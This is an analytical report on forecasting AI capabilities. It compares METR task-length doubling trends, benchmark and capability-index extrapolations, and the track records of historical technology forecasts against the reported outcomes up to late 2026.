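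They also checked whether the trend held for earlier models. They had originally measured only models from 2023 onwards, without the very short tasks. To test GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, they then wrote the short tasks, without looking at how AI models did on them. The later models alone gave a doubling time of 191 days, close to the 212 days for the whole period. Extended back four years from GPT-4 to GPT-2, the two rates give task lengths that differ by a factor of only 1.7. This is good evidence that growth was fairly steady before 2024, although only three models were new to the test and the 212-day fit also includes the later models.

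Kwa and colleagues then forecast when a model would reach a task length of one working month, or 167 hours. Using the long-term trend, they estimated late 2029, with an 80% range from late 2028 to early 2031. Using the recent trend, they gave a 50% chance that this would happen in 2027 or early 2028. These ranges account for the limited choice of tasks and models, noise in the human completion times and different fitting methods, but not for a future change in the growth rate. The forecast date depends much more on the growth rate than on the current task length. In their example, making the doubling time twice as long delays the one-month date by 4.8 years, while halving the current task length delays it by only 0.6 years.

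### Extending both lines to late 2026

The table extends both rates from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 59 minutes. The Opus 4.5 figure comes from AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), a podcast interview with a METR researcher. The Opus 4.6 figure and its 95% range come from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). The last figure is less precise. It comes from Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), which relays a press report that METR's November 2026 update put models including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at about a human work week, taken here as 40 hours.

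| Model | Months since start | METR's estimate | Seven-month line | Error factor | 104-day line | Error factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 5 | 2 h 17 min | 1 h 41 min | 1.4 too low | 2 h 56 min | 1.3 too high |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 9 | 4 h 50 min | 2 h 24 min | 2.0 too low | 6 h 4 min | 1.3 too high |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 11 | About 12 h (5.3 to 66 h) | 3 h 3 min | 3.9 too low | 9 h 52 min | 1.2 too low |
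| GPT-6 Astra, November 2026 update | 21 | About 40 h | 7 h 49 min | 5.1 too low | 67 h | 1.7 too high |

The last row uses the date of METR's update, but GPT-6 Astra was already available by then. If the row used mid-September instead, nearly 19 months after the start, the seven-month line would be 6.3 times too low and the 104-day line 1.1 times too high.

The seven-month line did badly, and by February 2026 it was below even the bottom of METR's range for Opus 4.6. The fastest doubling time in Kwa and colleagues' 95% range, 171 days, would have given only four hours, which is also below METR's range. Starting the line from the latest model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, made its errors smaller, because that model was above the long-term trend. The published forecast of one-month tasks in late 2029 implies a trend value of only about 35 minutes in February 2025. A forecast that started there would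 have had errors about 1.7 times larger.

The faster line was much more accurate, although it was based on fewer models. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (July 2025) described the faster pace as a doubling every four months. That rate gives 36 hours by the November 2026 update, almost exactly the reported figure. But in March 2025 a forecaster had little reason to prefer the faster line, and extrapolating OpenAI's 2018 trend in training compute, which was also short and steep, would have produced a very inaccurate forecast.

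People who adjusted the trend by judgement had mixed results:

- In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, looked back at arguments for very fast progress, which might have meant a task length of eight hours by then. That was 3.5 times too high.
- In January 2026, Cotra forecast 24 hours for the end of the year, slightly above the long-term trend, with a 60% range of about 15 to 40 hours. The reported work week is at the top of that range.
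- The newsletter Understanding AI extended a doubling time of six or seven months and expected week-long tasks in 2027. They arrived in 2026.

The original forecast of when models will complete one-month tasks will probably also prove too late. Going from 40 hours to 167, about one month of work, takes about two doublings. If each doubling takes seven months, models would reach 167 hours around the start of 2028, before the forecast's 80% range begins. If each takes 3.6 months, as Faisal reports, they would reach it by mid-2027.

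### Changes to the test

The figures in the table come from different versions of METR's test. Most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). In January 2026, METR switched to a larger set of 228 tasks, adding longer ones and removing some flawed ones. A forum post about the change, *METR Time Horizons*, calculates that the new estimates imply about tenfold growth a year, compared with about threefold before 2024.

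The choice of test can affect how accurate a forecast appears. GPT-5 originally scored 2 hours 17 minutes, but in 2026 Understanding AI put its score at around three hours. With the higher figure, the 104-day forecast for GPT-5 would have been almost exactly right, and the seven-month forecast would have been too low by a factor of 1.8. But the change of tasks cannot explain why the seven-month forecast failed, because it was already too low by a factor of two for Opus 4.5 on the original tasks.

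In March 2026, METR also found an error in its calculations. Correcting it lowered the estimate for Opus 4.6 from 14.5 hours to about 12.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes the November 2026 update, which changed the test again. The update added tasks estimated to take people far longer than the earlier ones (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). The 40-hour figure for GPT-6 Astra therefore depends partly on estimates of how long the tasks would take people.

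### Too few long tasks

A model's task length is easiest to measure with many tasks that it completes about half the time. By 2026, most of METR's tasks had become too easy for the best models. Opus 4.6 succeeded on 98% of the 82 tasks that take people up to four minutes and on 94% of the tasks that take them between 16 minutes and about an hour, according to *You're gonna need a bigger boat*, a LessWrong post. Adding more tasks of those lengths would barely help distinguish Opus 4.6 from a better model.

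The long tasks that matter are scarce. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports about 230 tasks in total, none longer than 30 hours, and identifies the choice of tasks as the largest source of uncertainty. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. METR also doesn't test every leading model, so there are few good estimates between February and November 2026.

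The original test also had few tasks at shorter lengths. *How to game the METR plot*, another forum post, points out that only six tasks were two to four hours long, and most of those came from cybersecurity contests. Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed all six, although its fitted curve predicts a success rate of roughly one in four on such tasks. The post argues that a developer could raise a model's score considerably by training it on cybersecurity contests.

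The human times are also uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, recalculated METR's results to include this uncertainty. Counting people's failed attempts raised the task lengths by 28% to 47%. If the timed workers were systematically faster or slower than typical workers by as much as individual workers differ from each other, the task lengths would change by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, because an error that affects all models equally doesn't change the growth rate.

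The score is more reliable than the individual figures, because a shared error in human times would raise or lower the starting point and the outcomes together. But METR may have used more skilled people for the harder tasks, in which case the error would not be shared equally. Long tasks would then look shorter than they are for typical workers, and growth would look too slow. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR.

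*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) questions whether equal steps on METR's scale mean equal progress. METR models a task's difficulty for AI as a straight-line function of the log of the time it takes humans. Nguyen and Fithian replaced the straight line with a flexible curve, which predicted the results of held-out tasks better. The curve is almost flat between two and 30 minutes, so tasks in that range are about equally hard for AI models. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

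Their correction matters most for models with task lengths of 2 to 15 minutes, which came out before Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The forecasts in the table start at 59 minutes, above the flat region. But nobody knows whether the curve has another flat or steep stretch beyond 30 hours, the range in which the next few years of forecasts will have to be scored.

### The score at 80% success

Someone who wants to rely on a model may care more about the tasks it completes 80% of the time. Kwa and colleagues found almost the same doubling time at this level, 213 days. The next table starts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 15 minutes and extrapolates using doubling times of 213 and 104 days. The GPT-5 figure comes from tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*. The Opus 4.6 figure is METR's first estimate, which the March correction raised slightly.

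| Model | METR's estimate at 80% success | 213-day line | 104-day line |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 25 min | 26 min | 45 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 h 3 min | 46 min | 2 h 31 min |

At 80% success, the slower line did better. It was almost exact for GPT-5 and 1.4 times too low for Opus 4.6, while the faster line was 1.8 and 2.4 times too high. In less than a year, the ratio of a model's 50% task length to its 80% task length grew from four to about 11. Newer models can sometimes complete very long tasks, but their reliability has improved more slowly. The claim that task length grew tenfold a year therefore holds for 50% success but not for 80%, at least up to February 2026.

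### The case for levelling off

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) argue in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that METR's data fit a slowdown at least as well as continued exponential growth. They fitted a logistic curve, which is a symmetric S-curve, to data on 15 leading models released up to November 2025. On the fitted curve, growth in hours per year peaked at the midpoint, 6 June 2025, and they concluded that growth might already be slowing.

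An S-curve of this kind reaches half its ceiling at its midpoint. METR's estimates on either side of the midpoint were 1 hour 32 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in April and 1 hour 50 minutes for xAI's Grok 4 in July. Half the ceiling was therefore about 1 hour 40 minutes, and the ceiling about 3 hours 20 minutes.

Models had passed that ceiling before the paper came out. METR had already published its estimate of 4 hours 50 minutes for Opus 4.5, which was not among the 15 models. Opus 4.6 came out four days before the paper's date, and the bottom of its range, 5.3 hours, is well above the ceiling. By November 2026, the ceiling was too low by a factor of about 12.

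The curve had fitted the past data very closely, with a mean squared error of 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. But Ge and colleagues measured these errors in minutes, which gives the early models almost no weight. A curve that gives five minutes for a model whose task length is five seconds is 60 times too high but adds only 24 to the total squared error. A curve that gives two hours for GPT-5 is only 12% too low but adds 289. The fit therefore depended mostly on a few models from 2025. METR had fitted its line to the logarithms of the task lengths, which avoids this problem. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the two fits are not directly comparable.

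METR argues generally against fitting S-curves to this series, without naming the paper. It sees no sign that growth is slowing, and without one, tiny differences in the data can produce very different estimates of the ceiling. The same problem makes adoption ceilings hard to estimate early.

Ge and colleagues proposed a second model, which multiplies two S-curves, one for an AI model's basic abilities and one for the reasoning skills that developers began training intensively in 2024. The curve for basic abilities had its midpoint in November 2024, and the curve for reasoning in June 2026. The combined forecast stayed close to METR's until about July 2026 and then levelled off.

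This version allowed for more growth, but it was also too low. It roughly followed METR's seven-month trend, which reaches only about five hours in July 2026, and Opus 4.6 had passed that in February. Reasoning could at most double after its midpoint, so if basic abilities had little room left to grow, the ceiling was around ten hours, about a quarter of the reported 40 hours.

These failures undermine the second model's numbers more than the idea behind it. Ge and colleagues prove that several S-curves multiplied together can look roughly exponential for a long time, as each new technology takes over from one that is levelling off. Growth stops once the last one levels off. On this view, extending METR's trend means assuming that breakthroughs like reasoning will keep arriving. Ge and colleagues say they aimed to show how fragile exponential forecasts are, not to make a rigorous forecast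 of their own. The data since February 2026 show that the slowdown did not come when their curves implied it would, but cannot rule out a later one.

*METR Time Horizons* also predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training behind much of the recent progress, made up a large share of spending on computing. The doubling time reported in November 2026 was 3.6 months, which still means growth of about tenfold a year, so the slowdown had not clearly begun.

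### The case for acceleration

Some forecasters expect the doubling time to keep shrinking. Kwa and colleagues give a reason why this might eventually happen. An AI that could complete any task a human expert can, however long, would have an infinite task length. If such a system ever arrives, growth must become faster than exponential first. They also expected AI to speed up AI research once task lengths reached tens of hours, a level task lengths have now reached.

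Another argument concerns β, which measures how steeply a model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. People also fail more often on longer tasks, so if a model's success rate falls no faster than theirs, there may be no task length at which people do better. A contributor to the LessWrong discussion *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* argues that the curves have been flattening and that the length of tasks models can complete could become infinite by a finite date. The widening gap between the task lengths at which models succeed 50% and 80% of the time is a sign of the same flattening. But the contributor calls the trend noisy, says it became statistically significant across companies only with Opus 4.5, and recommends extrapolating the task-length estimates directly instead.

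One forecast of accelerating growth is specific enough to score. A reply to tdo's post notes that the accelerating line in *AI 2027*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, has models completing four-hour tasks with 80% success by the end of 2025. METR's estimate for Opus 4.6, released five weeks after that date, was about one hour, so the forecast was nearly four times METR's estimate.

The 50% estimates did grow faster for a while. The table below gives the doubling time from each model to the next, starting with Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

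| Period | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| February to August 2025 | 135 days |
| August to November 2025 | 101 days |
| November 2025 to February 2026 | 56 days |
| February to November 2026 | 166 days |

By February 2026, this looked like strong acceleration. Extending the 56-day rate to the November update gives a forecast of about 430 hours, which is 11 times too high, or about five times too high if GPT-6 Astra is dated to mid-September. A forecaster who kept the 104-day rate would have done much better. The swings between periods may be mostly noise, since the range for Opus 4.6 alone runs from 5.3 to 66 hours.

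The best description of the 50% series so far is exponential growth that sped up abruptly around 2024, when the doubling time fell from about seven months to three and a half or four. METR found that an exponential fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. A faster exponential fits the later estimates best, but they are too few and too uncertain to rule out a gentle acceleration.

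### Work that is harder to check

METR's trend could be accurate and still be a poor forecast of what AI can do in ordinary jobs. Most of the test tasks have to be ones that software can score, and real work is often messier. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as unclear goals or changing conditions. The average score was 3.2 and none was above 8, while they estimated that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Each extra point of messiness lowered the AI models' success rate by about eight percentage points. Success rates improved at a similar pace on the more and less messy tasks, but none of these tasks was as messy as writing a research paper.

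The November 2026 update included some tasks that require judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. An extrapolation based on METR's measure put the length of tasks that the leading models could complete with 80% success at 26.7 hours in September 2026. Naam calculates that this was 133 times OpenAI's internal figure, which would therefore be about 12 minutes. The internal figure also grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolation implied.

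Part of that gap probably exists because the extrapolation used a general index of AI capabilities instead of METR's own measurements. To get from about one hour in February to 26.7 hours in September, the 80% task length would have had to double every 45 days. At the 104-day rate, it would have reached about four hours, which is still 21 times OpenAI's figure. The remaining difference is much larger than the errors of either METR trend line over the same period, so a forecaster interested in real research work would gain more from better data on that work than from a better estimate of the doubling time.

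## AI benchmark scores and combined capability indexes

Most AI benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions or tasks, give a score between 0 and 100%. A score that rises from 25% to 50% to 75% over two years cannot keep gaining 25 points a year, because it would reach 125% after two more years. But the odds, meaning the ratio of right answers to wrong ones, can keep growing at a steady rate. In the invented example below, a model starts with one right answer for every nine wrong ones, and its odds triple every year.

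| Year | Right answers per wrong answer | Score | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/9 | 10% | – |
| 1 | 1/3 | 25% | 15 |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 25 |
| 3 | 3 | 75% | 25 |
| 4 | 9 | 90% | 15 |
| 5 | 27 | 96% | 6 |

The score follows an S-curve, but the logarithm of the odds rises by 1.1 every year. Forecasters can therefore fit a straight line, a·t + b, to the log odds and convert it back into a score:

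score = 1/(1 + exp(−(a·t + b)))

The ceiling is easier to set for benchmark scores than for an adoption curve, because no score can exceed 100%. But when scores are very low or very high, a little luck can greatly change the estimated growth rate. On a 200-question test, going from one right answer to two doubles the odds of a correct answer, while going from 100 to 101 raises them by only 2%.

### Forecasts tested on held-out models

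In an early test, *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2024), David Owen predicted scores on BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, from the compute used to train each model. When Owen extrapolated to models with ten times as much compute, the average error was 6 percentage points for the combined score on a set of hard tasks and 18 points for individual tasks. Errors on individual tasks partly cancel in an average, so the combined score is easier to forecast.

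*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) compared six methods on 38 models and six benchmarks. Two methods predicted a model's benchmark score directly from its training compute or release date. The other four predicted a general measure of ability, then converted it into a benchmark score. One measure was the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two models' answers. The other was PC-1, the weighted combination of benchmark scores that best captures the differences between models.

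They sorted the models by release date into four groups of about equal size and forecast each group after the first from all the earlier groups. The table gives the root-mean-square error, in percentage points, for models that set records.

| Method | Starting from training compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through Elo | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through PC-1 | 10.5 | 8.2 |

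The method using release date with PC-1 did best, but the ranking of methods is uncertain because few models set records. Some test periods lasted only two months, so the errors are also weak evidence of how accurate forecasts a year ahead would be.

### The forecasts for January 2026

Pimpale and colleagues then published forecasts for three harder benchmarks, using release date and Elo. SWE-bench Verified tests models on fixing real software bugs, Cybench on cybersecurity challenges, and RE-Bench on machine-learning research skills.

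A model's score on such tests depends heavily on the software that gives the model tools and lets it retry. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified with the researchers' simple software and 62% with the best public version. The researchers therefore forecast scores separately for simple and highly tuned software.

| Benchmark | January 2026 forecast, simple software | January 2026 forecast, tuned software |
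|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% |
| RE-Bench (human experts = 1) | 0.73 | – |

By January 2026, developers' best published scores on SWE-bench Verified were slightly above 80%, including Anthropic's 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5. The 87% forecast was about six points too high, but much closer than assuming the score would stay at 62%. The forecast for simple software was about 20 points too low. Opus 4.5 scored about 74% on SWE-bench's own leaderboard, which runs every model with the same minimal tools.

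Pimpale and colleagues had warned that both forecasts might be too low because most of their data came from models without reasoning training. The forecast for simple software did turn out too low, but the one for tuned software did not. Tuning had added 29 points to Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score, but Opus 4.5 scored only about seven points higher with tuned software than with simple software. Part of the earlier rise in the best scores probably came from software improvements that could not continue at the same rate.

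Cybench results are harder to compare with the forecast because they depend on how many attempts a model gets at each challenge. The RE-Bench forecast also included a date for matching human experts, around December 2026, but its 95% range, from August 2025 to May 2033, is so wide that it is very hard to prove wrong.

### Putting many tests on one scale

Epoch AI finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, meaning that the best models score too close to the maximum for the test to distinguish them. Forecasters who want a longer record have to combine tests. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, did this with one formula for every model m and benchmark b:

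score = 1/(1 + exp(−α_b·(C_m − D_b)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α sets how quickly scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The formula can place models on one scale even if they weren't all scored on the same benchmarks. For example, it can compare an old model with a third model if a newer model shares benchmark 1 with the old one and benchmark 2 with the third.

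A computer chose the values that best fit 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The formula contains no dates, yet the capability of record-setting models rose at a roughly constant rate of 0.55 units a year (95% range 0.45 to 0.67). One year's gain is about the difference between GPT-4.5 (2.09) and GPT-5 (2.65). On a benchmark with α = 2, this rate would produce the yearly scores in the invented example above.

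Ho and colleagues extended the line by three years and forecast a capability of about 4.4 in October 2028. That converts to a METR task length of about 17 weeks. They called the forecast naive because it ignores what drives progress.

A single line seems too simple for their data. When they allowed the growth rate to change once, the best fit put the change in April 2024, with growth of 0.35 units a year before it and 0.69 after. Three more years of growth would take GPT-5's score to 3.7 at the earlier rate or 4.7 at the later one. The 95% range for the single line's slope gives 4.0 to 4.7, which excludes a return to the earlier rate. The evidence for the change is not conclusive, because the same method wrongly found an acceleration in 38% of simulated records that had none.

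### The current index and the change of pace

Epoch AI now publishes a regularly updated version, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), on a different scale. It sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150. Those models scored 1.81 and 2.65 in the original study, so one unit on the study's scale equals about 24 ECI points. The study's other scores, converted this way, are usually within about two points of those in the September 2026 index.

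| Estimate | Old units per year | ECI points per year |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, single line | 0.55 | 13 |
| Ho and colleagues, before April 2024 | 0.35 | 8 |
| Ho and colleagues, after April 2024 | 0.69 | 16 |
| ECI, non-reasoning models | – | 6 |
| ECI, reasoning models since September 2024 | – | 14 |

The last two rows come from Epoch AI's September 2026 analysis. It reports a larger speed-up than the original study did (from 6 to 14 points a year), but it divides the models by type instead of date and leaves out those released before 2023.

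Scores on the index can also change without any new progress, because Epoch AI recalculates all of them when it adds data. Gemini 3 Pro's score, for example, fell from 153.99 in an earlier Epoch AI analysis to 153.06 in September 2026. According to Epoch AI, the number of benchmarks had grown from 38 to 41 by June. Aigazine reports that the index also switched from scoring each of a model's settings separately to using the model's best result across settings. These revisions seem small compared with the trend, since the index currently rises by more than one point a month.

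Epoch AI extrapolated the trend in record-setting models up to June 2026 and predicted a score of 165.3 for 3 September, with a 90% range of 162 to 171. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that the model, released that month, scored 166. Extending Ho and colleagues' rate of improvement from GPT-5's score gives 164, two points too low after 13 months.

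A forecaster who had extended the trend line for non-reasoning models from September 2024 would have predicted a score of about 145 two years later, which is 21 points too low. That error is roughly the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. The accurate recent forecasts therefore used rates estimated largely after progress sped up.

Epoch AI's range also applies only to the next record-setting model, so a pause between records doesn't count as an error. In late August 2026, Epoch AI's trend line was at 165, but the best model in its data, Claude Fable 5, scored 162.5.

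If both trends continued to October 2028, Ho and colleagues' forecast would correspond to about 192 ECI points and Epoch AI's newer line to about 195. The agreement adds little confidence because the forecasts share a method and much of their data.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) used hindcasts to test whether progress had sped up. It fitted eight kinds of curve to each of four measures of AI ability and compared their errors, mainly on forecasts up to six months ahead. For three of the measures, including the ECI and METR's task length, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models did best overall. But nobody could have fitted the reasoning line before reasoning models existed, so this result is better evidence that the trend changed than that forecasters could have predicted the change.

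The fourth measure, based on a machine-learning test called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so an acceleration might not have shown up. The test also allows models only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not targeted. The three measures that did show acceleration are concentrated in mathematics and programming, where software can easily check answers. Epoch AI cautions that progress may not have sped up as much in other areas.

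### ARC-AGI-3

Combined indexes smooth out sudden jumps on individual tests. One of the largest jumps was on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test built from interactive environments. When it launched in March 2026, people could solve all the environments but leading AI models scored under 1%, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard set-up, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

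The table starts from an assumed score of 0.5% in March and shows what different early trends would have predicted for November.

| Assumed early trend | Forecast for November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Score rises by 0.5 points every six months | 1.2% |
| Odds double every six months | 1.3% |
| Odds double every three months | 3% |
| Odds double every month | 56% |
| Odds double every 27 days | 70% |

A straight line fitted to scores below 1% would have missed almost the whole rise. An S-curve could have predicted it, but only if the forecaster had chosen a doubling time of about a month. The forecaster could not have justified that choice from the early scores, because one lucky success can double the odds when scores are that low. Ho and colleagues note Owen's earlier finding that forecasts are especially difficult before a benchmark reaches the steep part of its curve. They also suspect that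 their method overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models have done well on them so far.

The ECI rose only from about 158.5 for GPT-5.4 Pro in March to 166 for GPT-6 Astra in September, which is close to its usual pace. A forecaster could therefore have predicted overall progress well but been completely wrong about ARC-AGI-3.

Scores also depend on the test set-up. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with the standard set-up in November, but 100% with one adapted to OpenAI's models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* had reported 99.9% for the earlier model in September. Someone who compared that figure with the 70.3% would wrongly conclude that the newer model was worse.

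### Can one index stand for many abilities?

A single index is useful for forecasting if models that do well on some tests also do well on others. Zhu (2026) examined this in *One Capability or Many?*, using a July 2026 snapshot of a public leaderboard. The main analysis covered 96 model configurations with scores on all 12 benchmarks, four of which imitate paid professional work or tasks that require tools. Every pair of benchmarks was positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.79.

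Zhu then predicted each of the four work-related scores from the other 11 benchmarks. A simple average of those benchmarks explained 77% of the variation, and three factors explained 81%. The improvement was statistically significant with the best-fitting method, but with some other methods the simple average did better. One number therefore accounts for most of the differences between models, though probably not all.

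Tests agree partly because newer models tend to be better at everything. Release date explained about half of the variation in the main factor. This helps an index track overall progress but makes it less informative about models released at the same time. Zhu also predicted one benchmark from others on the same date, so the 77% does not measure how well an index forecasts future scores.

GPT-6 Astra is an example of how much a model's scores can differ between fields. Lee gives it 170 on a version of the ECI for mathematics and 164 on one for software engineering, a gap equal to about five months of progress at the recent rate. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167 on the software engineering version.

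High scores may also not carry over to real jobs. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard expected of an employee, not even the two with the highest ECI scores. An employer could have an exactly correct forecast of the index and still not know when a model will be good enough to do a particular job.

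### When the test causes the error

Faults in the test can also make a forecast look wrong or right. Suppose a forecaster correctly predicts that a model will be able to solve 70% of a benchmark's tasks.

- If the model has also memorised the answers to a third of the tasks it cannot solve, it scores 80%.
- If the benchmark wrongly rejects a tenth of correct solutions, the model scores 63%.
- If both faults are present, it scores 72%, and the forecast looks accurate because the two errors nearly cancel.

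This kind of memorisation comes from contamination, which occurs when test questions or answers get into a model's training data. Sarma and colleagues report evidence of contamination across widely used tests. It may distort trends more than rankings. Zhu cites an AI price index built from benchmark scores, where removing the tests flagged for contamination barely changed the order of the models but changed the index by 0.49 log points a year, or a factor of about 1.6.

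In February 2026, OpenAI said that SWE-bench Verified had lost its value, because models had seen some of its problems in training and many of the tests OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026). Pimpale and colleagues had assumed that a perfect model would score 100%. If flawed tests made 5% of the tasks impossible to pass, a forecast that set the maximum score at 95% would have been about 83% instead of 87%, removing most of the six-point error. Contamination would have raised scores, so the published scores can't be used to judge how well the forecasters predicted models' real ability to fix bugs.

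A change in an index can create the same confusion. In September 2026, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra 61 points on its Intelligence Index. By November, after the firm introduced a new version of the index, the same model scored about 57, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra scored five points higher, at about 62. A forecaster who compared that 62 with the original 61 would have found one point of progress instead of five.

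## Whether historical error rates apply to AI trends

There are thousands of scored forecasts for older technologies but only a handful for AI. Anyone estimating an error range for an AI trend therefore has to decide how much to rely on the older record. The table compares the main forecasts of both kinds. "Change" is the factor by which the quantity actually grew, or its price fell, over the forecast period.

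| Quantity | Years of data | Years ahead | Years ahead ÷ years of data | Change | Error factor | Actual progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costs of 62 products, typical | 10 to 39 | 10 | Varies | About 2 | 1.5 | Mixed |
| Adoption of technologies, from 5% to 50% of ceiling | Varies | Varies | Varies | 10 | 2.8 | Often faster than forecast |
| Solar modules, from 2013 | 33 | 10 | 0.3 | 3.5 | 1.3 | Faster |
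| DRAM, from 2013 | 36 | 8.8 | 0.2 | 3.2 | 17 | Slower |
| Hard disks, from 2013 | 19 | 8.8 | 0.5 | 2.6 | 64 | Slower |
| DNA sequencing, from 2007 | 5 | 5 | 1.0 | 1,080 | 126 | Faster |
| DNA sequencing, from 2013 | 12 | 8.6 | 0.7 | 9 | 125 | Slower |
| Training compute, OpenAI's 2018 trend | 5 | 7.7 | 1.5 | 3,300 | 48,000 | Slower |
| Training compute, Epoch AI's 2022 trend | 12 | 5.1 | 0.4 | 1,700 | 1.4 | Faster |
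| Task length, seven-month doubling | 6 | 1.7 | 0.3 | 41 | 5.1 | Faster |
| Task length, 104-day doubling | 1 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 41 | 1.7 | Slower |

The twofold change in the first row comes from the median technology among Farmer and Lafond's 53, whose log cost falls by 0.07 a year. The 2022 compute forecast starts from GPT-3, released in 2020, so its first two years overlap with the data it was based on.

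Six of the nine forecasts for single quantities missed by a factor of five or more, and in all six the rate of progress had changed. The change had often begun before the forecast period. DRAM and disk prices were already falling more slowly by 2013, sequencing costs had nearly stopped falling in about 2011, and task length had started to double faster in 2024. In these cases, averaging recent data with older data from a long record hid the change. Using a short record did not solve the problem, as OpenAI's compute trend shows.

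The ratio of years ahead to years of data predicts the error poorly. The DRAM forecast had the lowest ratio in the table and missed by a factor of 17, while the 104-day trend had the highest and missed by a factor of 1.7. The errors also had no consistent direction, since progress was faster than forecast in four of the nine cases and slower in five.

The clearest difference between the two groups is speed. Task length grew 41-fold in 21 months. A product improving at the median historical rate would need about 53 years to change that much.

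### The historical formula applied to task length

The calculation below applies Farmer and Lafond's error formula to METR's seven-month doubling trend as it stood in February 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet's task length was 59 minutes. It is an illustration, not a forecast by METR or by Farmer and Lafond.

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Drift, 0.693 ÷ (7/12) | 1.19 a year |
| Volatility from the historical line, 0.02 + 0.76 × 1.19 | 0.92 |
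| Error term for two years ahead, with m = 6 and θ = 0.63 | 3.77 |
| Standard deviation of the log error, 0.92 × √3.77 | 1.8 |
| Error factor at one standard deviation | 6 |

The median forecast for February 2027 is 10.6 hours, with a range of 1.8 to 64 hours at one standard deviation either way. At 21 months, the historical formula gives an error factor of 5.0. The seven-month line was too low by a factor of 5.1, which is an ordinary miss by that formula.

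For OpenAI's compute trend, with a drift of 2.45 and five years of data, the formula gives an error factor of about 48,000 after 7.7 years, which matches the actual miss. A range that wide reflects the uncertainty in the forecast, but it is no use for planning a data centre.

The AI series themselves suggest a much lower volatility. There are two rough ways to estimate it for task length:

- Kwa and colleagues' 95% range for the doubling time, 171 to 249 days, corresponds to a drift between 1.02 and 1.48. In a random walk, the standard error of the drift is K/√m, so a range that wide after six years implies a volatility of about 0.29.
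- ryan_greenblatt put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. If every year from 2020 to 2023 grew at the historical rate, the six yearly rates have a standard deviation of 0.27.

With a volatility of 0.3, the two-year error factor drops from 6 to 1.8. But that range is too narrow, because the seven-month line's error after 21 months would then be about three standard deviations, outside even the wider 95% range that Student's t-distribution gives for six yearly changes.

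Part of the gap between 0.3 and 0.92 comes from smoothing, because both rough estimates rely on fitted lines, which remove the jumps between one model and the next. Measuring from each leading model to its successor since Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and allowing for the unequal gaps between models, gives a volatility of about 0.7, or about 0.2 without Opus 4.6. METR's error range for that model is wide enough to account for the jump.

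The historical line is also uncertain, because a drift of 1.19 is beyond all the data used to fit it. The fastest of the 53 technologies, DNA sequencing, had a drift of 0.84. Farmer and Lafond also fitted a curve to the same points:

K = e^(−0.68) × (yearly fall in log cost)^0.72

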